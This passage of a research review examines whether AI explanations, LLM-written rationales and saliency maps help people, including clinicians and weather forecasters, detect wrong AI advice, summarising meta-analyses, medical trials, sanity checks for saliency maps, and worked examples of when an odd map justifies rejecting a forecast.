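| AI with explanations vs AI alone as an aid | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| | Haag | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI with explanations vs no help | Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| | Haag | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI vs people alone | Vaccaro and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
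| People with AI vs the better of the two | Vaccaro and colleagues | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

AI advice clearly helps people, but explanations add very little to that benefit. An effect of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one without them about 52.5% of the time. In the beer-review experiment, the scores of people with AI help had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, so an effect of this size would raise the average score by about half a percentage point.

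Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag graded the studies for risk of bias and found an effect of 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in low-risk ones, where it was not significant. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

The effect was 0.11 for attributions (the type of explanation that includes saliency maps), 0.07 for explanations based on similar examples, and −0.02 for explanations showing what would have changed the answer. These differences were not significant, so they are no reason to prefer saliency maps.

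The two estimates for the effect of explanations also use slightly different comparisons. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, so their estimate of 0.07 leaves out the main comparison in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Haag counted advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation. It is reassuring that the two results agree, although they draw on many of the same studies.

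Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, and suggest that researchers give explanations less emphasis. Their comparison is weaker evidence than Haag's, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many other ways. The relative skill of people and AI did matter a great deal. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (an effect of 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

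They illustrate this with three tasks that one research team ran in the same way. Two of the tasks gave opposite results. People alone identified 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, experienced forecasters may use guidance more selectively than online workers do, at least in the kinds of weather they know well.

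All three meta-analyses measure overall performance, so they can't show whether explanations changed nothing or made people follow both right and wrong advice more often.

### Explanations written by language models

Since the early experiments, language models have made it easy to produce explanations in fluent prose. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether these work better in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. The AI predictions came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and were right roughly 70% of the time. For each task, one group saw only the AI prediction, while the others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

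People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase was less certain for mildly persuasive explanations, and it tapered off for the extreme ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more.

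Unchanged accuracy is weak evidence by itself. If an AI is right 70% of the time and people follow both its right and its wrong predictions five percentage points more often, their accuracy should rise by two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment of this size could easily miss. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise 2.3 times as much as reliance on right ones. The separate figures for right and wrong predictions are therefore more informative, but they need confirmation because the analysis was exploratory.

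*The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises some supporting evidence from a different task. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's explanations lowered people's accuracy when its answers were wrong.

Another experiment, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), did not find this effect. In it, 208 people checked facts with an AI. Each person saw eight claims, along with the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong on half the claims. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw neither. Everyone could click to read the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

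| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

The small differences between the groups were not significant. Explanations neither made people follow wrong verdicts more often nor helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants still rated both kinds as more helpful than no explanation. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints this experiment, so the two works are not independent evidence.)

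Warren and colleagues believe access to the documents explains this result. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In an earlier study where people had to follow links to outside sources, they clicked at least one link only 22–28% of the time.

However, explanations reduced checking. People without them were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than people who saw explanations of the verdict (57%) or the uncertainty (55%). This did not measurably harm their decisions in this study, but a forecaster who skips the radar data after reading a convincing explanation might make a worse decision.

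In Mishra and colleagues' car-price experiment, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16%, which would lift accuracy from 62% to about 65%. The result was only just statistically significant. The researchers found no evidence that explanations made people reject wrong advice less often, but they caution that explanations were not shown to help people tell right advice from wrong. The advice was right three times in four, so people could have improved this much by following all advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

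### When explanations make checking cheaper

The best evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether to accept advice or make the effort to check it or do the task themselves. In their account, people pick the option that seems to offer the most benefit for the effort.

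For example, suppose a right answer is worth ten minutes of effort to someone, and the AI is wrong one time in five. Accepting its advice unchecked then loses the equivalent of two minutes of effort on average. If the task takes only one minute, the person might as well do it themselves, and an explanation makes no difference. If the task takes five minutes, they will accept the advice unless an explanation lets them check the answer in one minute. An explanation that takes four minutes to check will not change their behaviour.

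Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and those that took less effort to understand reduced it more. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts. If the right answer in the example were worth 30 minutes, the person would lose six minutes by accepting unchecked advice, and would do better to spend five on the task.

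The theory could also explain why earlier experiments had disappointing results. Reading an explanation of a logic question takes about as much effort as answering it. In another experiment, people judged a meal's nutritional content from a photograph, and the explanation listed the ingredients. Adding up the ingredients was about as hard as judging the meal directly.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, later argued that explanations help only if they let people verify the answer. A proposed route through a maze is easy to verify, because anyone can trace it and see whether it hits a wall. Highlighted words in a beer review are less useful. They show that the reviewer wrote "delicious", but people still have to read the rest to find out whether the reviewer liked the beer.

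A forecaster can't verify a hail forecast before the hail is due. A saliency map can at most make some of the reasons for the forecast, such as a patch of simulated rotation, easier to check. If it highlights a broad area of moist air, there may be nothing specific to check, and then studying the map only takes time away from other data.

The cost-benefit account also suggests that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI in the example were wrong only one time in 20, people who accepted its advice unchecked would lose half a minute on average, so even a one-minute check would no longer seem worthwhile. Missing a tornado does far more harm than failing to solve a maze, so forecasters have a stronger reason to check, but they have only a few minutes to do it.

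Explanations affect people differently. In Cau and Spano (2025), when advice was wrong and given with low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people who generally don't enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among those who do. The reduction fits the idea that explanations make advice easier to check, but the increase is harder to reconcile with it, because people who enjoy thinking should be the most willing to check.

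### Making people think before they accept advice

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues tested three "cognitive forcing" designs meant to make people think for themselves. According to He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) in *Knowing About Knowing*, one design showed the advice only on request, another required people to make their own decision first, and the third made them wait for it.

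These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people follow correct advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose between designs by their ratings.

An enforced wait would be hard to justify during a five-minute warning cycle. Forecasters could more realistically make their own judgement before looking at the guidance, especially for outlooks, though they might then anchor on that first judgement.

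### Do people follow too much advice or too little?

Greater acceptance does no harm if people were already too sceptical, but researchers disagree about whether people more often accept wrong advice or reject right advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe overreliance, or accepting wrong advice, as the most frequent error in experiments with AI advice. In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues also treat it as a serious concern in recent research. But in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected about two thirds of the advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

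Researchers disagree partly because they define overreliance differently. Berger and colleagues counted only cases in which people initially disagreed with the advice, while many experiments also count mistakes that people would have made without it.

Whether people more often accept wrong advice or reject right advice also depends on the AI's accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, and people used 36% of its wrong verdicts and declined 27% of its right ones, so overreliance was the more common error. At the same rates, if an AI judged 90 of 100 claims correctly, people would accept about four wrong verdicts and decline about 24 right ones. They would probably trust a more accurate AI more, which would narrow the gap, but most of their errors could still come from rejecting good advice.

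Other recent experiments also found that people made too little use of advice. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports two experiments in which 89 people received answers from seven artificial advisers. Some advisers were better than the participant and some worse, and they differed in how confident they appeared. Participants adapted to the advisers but still benefited less from the advice than they could have.

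One reason may be overconfidence. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people worked on logic problems with advice from an AI, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on it too little. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not help. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes made their self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overrated themselves then used the advice more appropriately. But the tutorial could make people who had underrated themselves use the advice less appropriately, possibly because they came to think they were better than the AI.

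Wrong advice can mislead experts too. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced trivia players in competitive matches. For some questions, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct suggestions, and wrong suggestions misled them 1.7% of the time. Teams with AI did better than the teams or the AI did alone. But when one system agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time.

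This last result matters for forecasters, who usually have several sources of guidance. If one model supports their mistaken first impression, they may dismiss another that is right. When the trivia players and AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the highest reported confidence worked hardly better than chance.

Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. This kind of increase in acceptance improves decisions. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question. Those features did not predict a correct answer, while others, such as coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question, did.

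## Do saliency maps help trained experts catch a model's errors?

In experiments so far, saliency maps have mostly not helped trained experts catch a model's errors. Medicine is the closest comparison with forecasting, because clinicians also interpret images, often in a hurry, and are responsible for the result. In the largest of these trials, heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm a biased model did to clinicians' diagnoses, even though the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. Explanations that also name the feature a model has found look more promising, but the evidence for them is limited too.

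### A model that read old age as pneumonia

The strongest trial is still *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), because it randomly assigned the heatmaps and used models that the researchers knew to be biased. It tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was the cause.

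Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Of the clinicians, 226 saw heatmaps with the predictions and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bone, which becomes less dense with age, instead of the lungs.

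Clinicians working without AI were 73.0% accurate. Adding the reported changes to that baseline gives the accuracy in each group:

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9 points) | 77.4% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3 points) | 63.9% (−9.1 points) |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have reduced accuracy slightly or improved it modestly, but they are very unlikely to have restored all 11.3 points that clinicians lost, since even the top of the interval is less than two thirds of that loss.

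The trial doesn't show that heatmaps increased overreliance either. Clinicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without them, both with the standard model and with the biased ones, although neither difference is well established. If heatmaps had simply made clinicians more willing to accept predictions, accuracy should have risen with the standard model but fallen further with the biased ones.

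The result is discouraging because this error should have been easy to spot from the heatmap, which visibly highlighted bone instead of the lungs. To benefit, a clinician had to notice this, infer that the model was probably not assessing the lungs, and disregard the prediction. Sarah Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Even clinicians who did all this would only have got back to about 73% accuracy, because the heatmap gave them a reason to reject the prediction but didn't supply the right diagnosis.

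### Showing the heatmap before the verdict

A newer experiment separated the heatmap from the AI's diagnosis. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each was allocated three of 21 examinations of the arm, wrist, hand and fingers. They first decided whether an image showed an injury or disease, then saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and decided again before seeing the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence.

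The AI had performed well on its own test data but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, so the researchers had nine cases of wrong advice to study.

| Participants and AI diagnosis | No AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| All, AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Qualified, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

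When the AI was right, the heatmap did not improve accuracy for the participants as a whole, but then seeing the AI's diagnosis raised it by 13 points. Apparently they could not tell from the heatmap what the AI had concluded. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell at each step, but these changes were not statistically significant.

On examinations that showed an injury or disease, the heatmap significantly reduced accuracy, from about 66% to 58%. The AI's diagnosis then raised it to 72%. Perhaps a bright patch in the wrong place drew people's attention away from something they had already found.

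Students said the heatmap had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. Both groups' trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale over the study, which was sensible given how often it was wrong. On the examinations where it was wrong, both groups still finished less accurate than they had started, so their lower overall trust did not protect them from its errors.

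The experiment has clear weaknesses. Everyone saw the heatmap before the diagnosis, so Rainey and colleagues could not measure the effect of the diagnosis alone. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones, which is unlikely in a hospital.

### When marking the important area speeds acceptance

Physicians may also agree faster with advice that points to a place on the image. 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays in 2022 with advice from a simulated AI that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which was boxes drawn around the areas that supposedly mattered. Others saw what the researchers called a global explanation, which was a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison, although it too accompanied a single case.

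| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was significant only for correct advice. Physicians with boxes considered the advice for about 19 seconds, compared with 23 for the other group. They aligned with it more quickly whether it was right or wrong. They rated it no more useful than the other group did, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the effect.

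Faster agreement helped here because the advice was right three quarters of the time. Overall accuracy works out at about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical examples, a gain that came from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice. Assuming the figures for wrong advice are accurate, the boxes would lose their advantage only if the advice were wrong more than three quarters of the time.

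The study's design limits the comparison with saliency maps. No group saw the advice without an explanation, and radiologists drew the boxes by hand, making them more precise when the simulated AI was more confident. With a real attribution method, the highlighted areas are not guaranteed to be more precise when the model is more confident.

### What other tests with specialists found

Reviews of this research can look more favourable than the individual experiments. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 that measured it.

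The count is misleading because nearly all of the gain in one of the positive results came from the AI's prediction, not the saliency map. Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate when they also had a saliency map. The further 0.8-point gain was not statistically significant. Of the decisions surgeons changed because of the saliency map, 31% changed for the worse.

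Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. Their review did not include the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, which would have counted against heatmaps.

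A larger experiment on wrong advice supports the same conclusion. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, gave radiologists AI suggestions about mammograms with no explanation, a partial one or an extensive one. According to Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. People designed those explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't explain the result.

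More detailed explanations may make experts less accurate. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly elaborate explanations of a breast-cancer model, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians diagnosed less accurately with the elaborate explanations than with the AI's prediction alone.

Clinicians may also not look at an explanation when they most need it. In an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. Carlile and colleagues added predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps to an emergency department's routine work, and the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. That study tested the predictions and heatmaps together, but it suggests that a tool can perform well and still have no effect on a busy ward.

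### Explanations that name a feature

The best recent result in favour of explanations comes from a dermatology study that used text as well as heatmaps. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, and later saw the same images with the diagnosis, a highlighted region and text naming the established visual characteristic that the model had detected there. Dermatologists had annotated the training images with these characteristics, so the model learned to report them in dermatologists' terms.

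Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and moles, rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

Some of the gain may come from greater acceptance of the model's advice. The model alone scored 86.5% on the test set from which the researchers drew the images, so dermatologists could expect to improve by agreeing with it more often. In the cases with eye-tracking data, their agreement with it rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. Familiarity may also have helped, because they had seen every image before, although Chanda and colleagues cite research suggesting that physicians remember medical images poorly. Testing the region without the text would have shown how much the text contributed.

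Showing the AI's confidence with a heatmap may also help. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested only four radiologists, on a category of suspicious breast findings. A heatmap alone did not improve their accuracy, but a heatmap with the AI's confidence improved it by 2.8%. Their willingness to change a diagnosis depended mostly on the AI's confidence, so the heatmap may have added little. They found the heatmap unintuitive because it was brightest at the border of the tumour, whereas they concentrated on the lesion itself.

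Textual explanations can mislead too. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared textual and visual explanations, found that explanations improved performance when they were correct and the AI was right, or incorrect and the AI was wrong. Users were more likely to agree with a wrong AI if the explanation contained correct information. For example, an accurate description of a mole's irregular border could make a wrong diagnosis of melanoma more convincing.

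### Why the location isn't enough

An attribution measures how much an input contributed to the output, but not what the model computed from that input. Suppose a hail model receives only two neighbouring radar pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with values of 3 and 1. The table uses integrated gradients with a baseline of zero to compare three possible models.

| What the model computes | Attributions today | Output today | Output if both pixels are 3 |
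|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 3, 1 | 4 | 6 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 3, −1 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2^2$ | 3, 1 | 4 | 12 |

The first model responds to the total strength of the echo, and the second to the contrast between the pixels. The third responds more and more steeply as the second pixel brightens. Many saliency maps omit the sign of each pixel's effect, which makes the maps for these three models identical. Keeping the sign would distinguish the second model from the others, but not the first from the third. Yet the three models would give completely different outputs for a storm with two strong pixels, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from today's map.

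When a saliency map doesn't show why a highlighted region matters, people tend to supply a reason from their own knowledge. *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* points out that clinicians must work out the reason themselves, and may assume that the model used the same features they would. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study faced the same problem when they had a heatmap but no diagnosis.

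Users also often don't know which error to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that demonstrably relied on artefacts planted in the images. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what the artefact was. Attributions, concept-based explanations and rankings of influential training examples were all ineffective, especially for hard-to-see artefacts such as a blurred background.

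A heatmap can highlight a stray label in the corner of an X-ray, but it has no obvious place to mark blur, which affects the whole image. In weather data, a small change in a radar's calibration would pose the same problem because it slightly alters every echo.

Adebayo and colleagues also sometimes found the opposite error, where attributions made a model appear to depend on an artefact when it didn't. So an expert who rejected advice whenever the map looked strange would also reject some sound advice.

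### What carries over to forecasters?

None of these experiments included weather forecasters, so the comparison that follows is reasoning, not evidence.

The most obvious difference between forecasters and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study is feedback. The clinicians used an unfamiliar model for six patients, while a forecaster may use the same guidance all season and usually learns within hours or days what the weather did. With enough cases, forecasters could learn that a certain kind of saliency map tends to accompany bad guidance, much as they already learn each model's usual errors.

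Severe weather cases, however, accumulate slowly. Suppose a strange-looking map appears in one severe event in ten, and the guidance is wrong in half of those events. After 50 events, a forecaster would have seen about five strange maps. The chance that the guidance was wrong in at most one of those five is about 19% ($6/32$), so nearly one forecaster in five would have good reason to think that strange maps are harmless.

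Forecasters can also compare guidance with independent observations. This should help, but the clinicians had independent evidence too (symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results), and the biased models still lowered their accuracy by 11 points. Forecasters have the added advantage of a steady supply of new evidence. If the guidance gives a storm a high probability of hail, the next few radar scans may show the storm collapsing. This advantage is greatest for warnings and much smaller for an outlook issued before any storm has formed.

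Experience probably offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions about mammograms that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Good guidance on ordinary days could similarly build forecasters' trust in a model before a rare event.

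In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%. The share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%, but each figure is based on only 30 ratings. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable.

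Most of the forecasters Cains and colleagues interviewed were experienced, so they might resist wrong guidance better than most of the people in these experiments. But even a forecaster with long experience of everyday weather may have worked very few violent tornadoes, and may be closer to a novice when forecasting one.

Forecasters have little time to consult saliency maps when issuing warnings. The physicians who saw boxes on chest X-rays spent about 19 seconds considering each piece of advice. At that rate, a forecaster with ten storms on the screen would need more than three minutes of a five-minute warning cycle to consider the guidance. Many participants in the Warn-on-Forecast trial barely used the explanation graphics even with far more time, so the graphics had little chance to cause overreliance or help them catch errors.

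A saliency map is most likely to help when the forecaster already disagrees with the guidance and has time to find out why, as with Forecaster 5's unexpected supercell. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists examined images more closely when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they saw explanations. An error that the forecaster finds believable is harder to catch, because nothing prompts a closer look.

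Researchers could test this by adapting Jabbour and colleagues' design. They could train one hail model to rely on the edge of the radar coverage and another to rely on the time of day, then mix both models' forecasts into archived cases. A saliency map over the radar image could reveal the first error but not the second, because the time of day doesn't correspond to any part of the image. If forecasters with maps rejected more of the first model's wrong forecasts while still accepting sound guidance, the maps would have helped them catch an error. If they also became more willing to accept the second model's forecasts, the maps would have falsely reassured them.

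## Can a physically plausible saliency map mislead a forecaster?

A physically plausible saliency map can mislead a forecaster, because it can highlight the feature they would look for even when the forecast is wrong or the model relied mainly on something else. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good forecast because its map looks strange. None of the trials with forecasters measured how often they make either mistake, so the evidence comes from tests of the maps and the models.

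A saliency map's plausibility is how well it fits what the forecaster knows about the atmosphere, and its faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computed. Both are separate from whether the forecast is right.

### One storm, eight possibilities

Suppose a model receives radar data and the time of day, but no temperatures, and predicts large hail from a storm. Its saliency map looks sensible if it is brightest over the strong echo high in the storm, but odd if brightest over apparently clear air 50 km away.

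| Map | Faithful? | Forecast | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Yes | Right | The model responded to the strong echo, and hail fell |
| Sensible | Yes | Wrong | The model responded to the strong echo, but the hail melted in warm air on the way down |
| Sensible | No | Right | The model relied on the time of day, the map traced the brightest echo anyway, and hail fell |
| Sensible | No | Wrong | The model relied on the time of day, the map traced the brightest echo anyway, and only rain fell |
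| Odd | Yes | Right | The model responded to a faint line where winds met and fed the storm, and hail fell |
| Odd | Yes | Wrong | The model responded to echoes from a wind farm, and only rain fell |
| Odd | No | Right | The model responded to the strong echo, a poor baseline put the bright patch elsewhere, and hail fell |
| Odd | No | Wrong | The model responded to the strong echo, a poor baseline put the bright patch elsewhere, and the hail melted |

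A forecaster on shift can see only whether the saliency map looks sensible. They soon learn from the storm whether the forecast was right, but they may never learn whether the map showed what the model relied on.

The melted hail is the hardest error to catch because the map is correct. The prediction was reasonable given the model's inputs, but they lacked the temperature data that would have changed it. A forecaster could catch the error by checking the height of the freezing level, but nothing in the map suggests doing so. The faint line of converging winds poses the opposite risk. A forecaster who dismissed that map as nonsense would reject a correct forecast and overlook a real feature of the storm's surroundings.

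### When does an odd map justify rejecting the forecast?

Suppose the hail guidance is right in 80 cases out of 100, and odd maps accompany 40% of its wrong forecasts but only 15% of its right ones. Then 8 wrong forecasts and 12 right ones have odd maps. A forecaster who reverses all 20 corrects 8 errors but introduces 12, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

In weather where the guidance is right only 60 times in 100, the same percentages give 16 wrong forecasts and 9 right ones with odd maps. Reversing them now raises accuracy from 60% to 67%. In general, if $p$ is the guidance's accuracy, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of wrong and right forecasts that have odd maps, reversing helps when

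$$a(1-p) > bp, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The threshold here is 0.40/0.55, or about 73%, so an odd map is a much better reason to reject guidance in weather the model is known to handle badly.

The forecaster could also treat an odd map as a reason to recheck the forecast. In the example with 80% accuracy, 40% of the forecasts with odd maps are wrong, compared with 15% of those with sensible maps, so a forecaster with limited time should check the odd ones first. But 12 of the 20 errors come with sensible maps, so a forecaster who checks only the odd ones will miss most of the model's errors.

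These percentages are invented. Developers could measure the real ones by asking forecasters to label maps from archived cases without showing them the outcome.

### The case for checking plausibility

People who favour plausibility checks argue that verification alone cannot expose a model whose forecasts are accurate for the wrong reasons. Suppose a faulty radar drew a streak across the screen throughout an unusually stormy summer. A hail model trained on that summer might learn to associate the streak with hail. It would score well on other days from the same summer, then get worse once engineers repaired the radar. A saliency map that was bright along the streak could reveal the problem before the repair.

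ECMWF lists such spurious correlations among the flaws that explanations can detect. Higgs and colleagues suggest that unrealistic gradients or attributions during extreme events could show that a model has failed to learn the underlying physics. Such a check would be especially useful because extreme events are rare, so verification scores for them are based on few cases.

The best evidence for this argument comes from Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They trained four networks to imitate convection in a fluid heated from below. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12% over 100 steps. The researchers then computed gradients showing how the forecast temperature in one region depended on the fluid's earlier state, and compared them with those from the adjoint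 of the physical equations.

| Network, from most to least accurate forecasts | Similarity to physical pattern (1 = same pattern) | Error relative to size of physical gradients |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.3 | 2 |
| AFNO | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 0.3 | 2 |

All the figures are approximate averages. A blank map of zeros would have a relative error of exactly 1, so three of the four networks did worse than that by this measure. The Swin Transformer made the second-best forecasts, but its gradients were no closer to the physical ones than the least accurate network's were.

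Chen and colleagues also made small changes to the starting state and found that each network responded much as its own gradients predicted. So even the physically wrong gradients were faithful to the networks. These errors matter in practice because the networks also incorrectly predicted how uncertainty in the starting state would grow. A forecaster might reasonably use a single forecast from such a network but distrust an ensemble made by varying its starting conditions.

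A hurricane forecast shows how developers might use such a check. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) present software that explains forecasts from models built like Google's GraphCast. They examined a forecast for a point in Louisiana six hours after Hurricane Laura made landfall in August 2020. The model accurately predicted the temperature about 800 metres above the ground, and the attributions were concentrated around that point, mostly on the temperature six hours earlier. The model predicted rainfall poorly, and the most influential inputs to that prediction were temperature and pressure patterns higher up. Moisture and wind, which physically drive rainfall, contributed little.

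Lucatelli and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model, whose grid is coarse, may have resorted to associating rain with large-scale weather patterns. They chose the rainfall example because the forecast was bad, so it can't show how often similar maps accompany good forecasts. The tidy temperature map is also less reassuring than it looks, because the network has a built-in connection that copies each point's previous value to the output, which made some influence at the point itself inevitable.

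### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputing the maps. This erases what the network learned, so a map that describes the original network should change substantially, but some maps barely changed.

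The least responsive methods were guided backpropagation (a modified form of the gradient) and its variants. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines sharp changes in an image without using the network.

The researchers also used a data randomisation test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). It compares a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on images with shuffled labels. The second network cannot have learned the real connection between images and labels, so if both produce the same map, the map does not show that connection.

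A saliency map that only picks out edges is especially risky in meteorology because many important weather features are edges. A cold front, for example, is a narrow zone where temperature changes sharply. An edge detector applied to a temperature map would trace the front, and a forecaster might conclude that the model had detected it.

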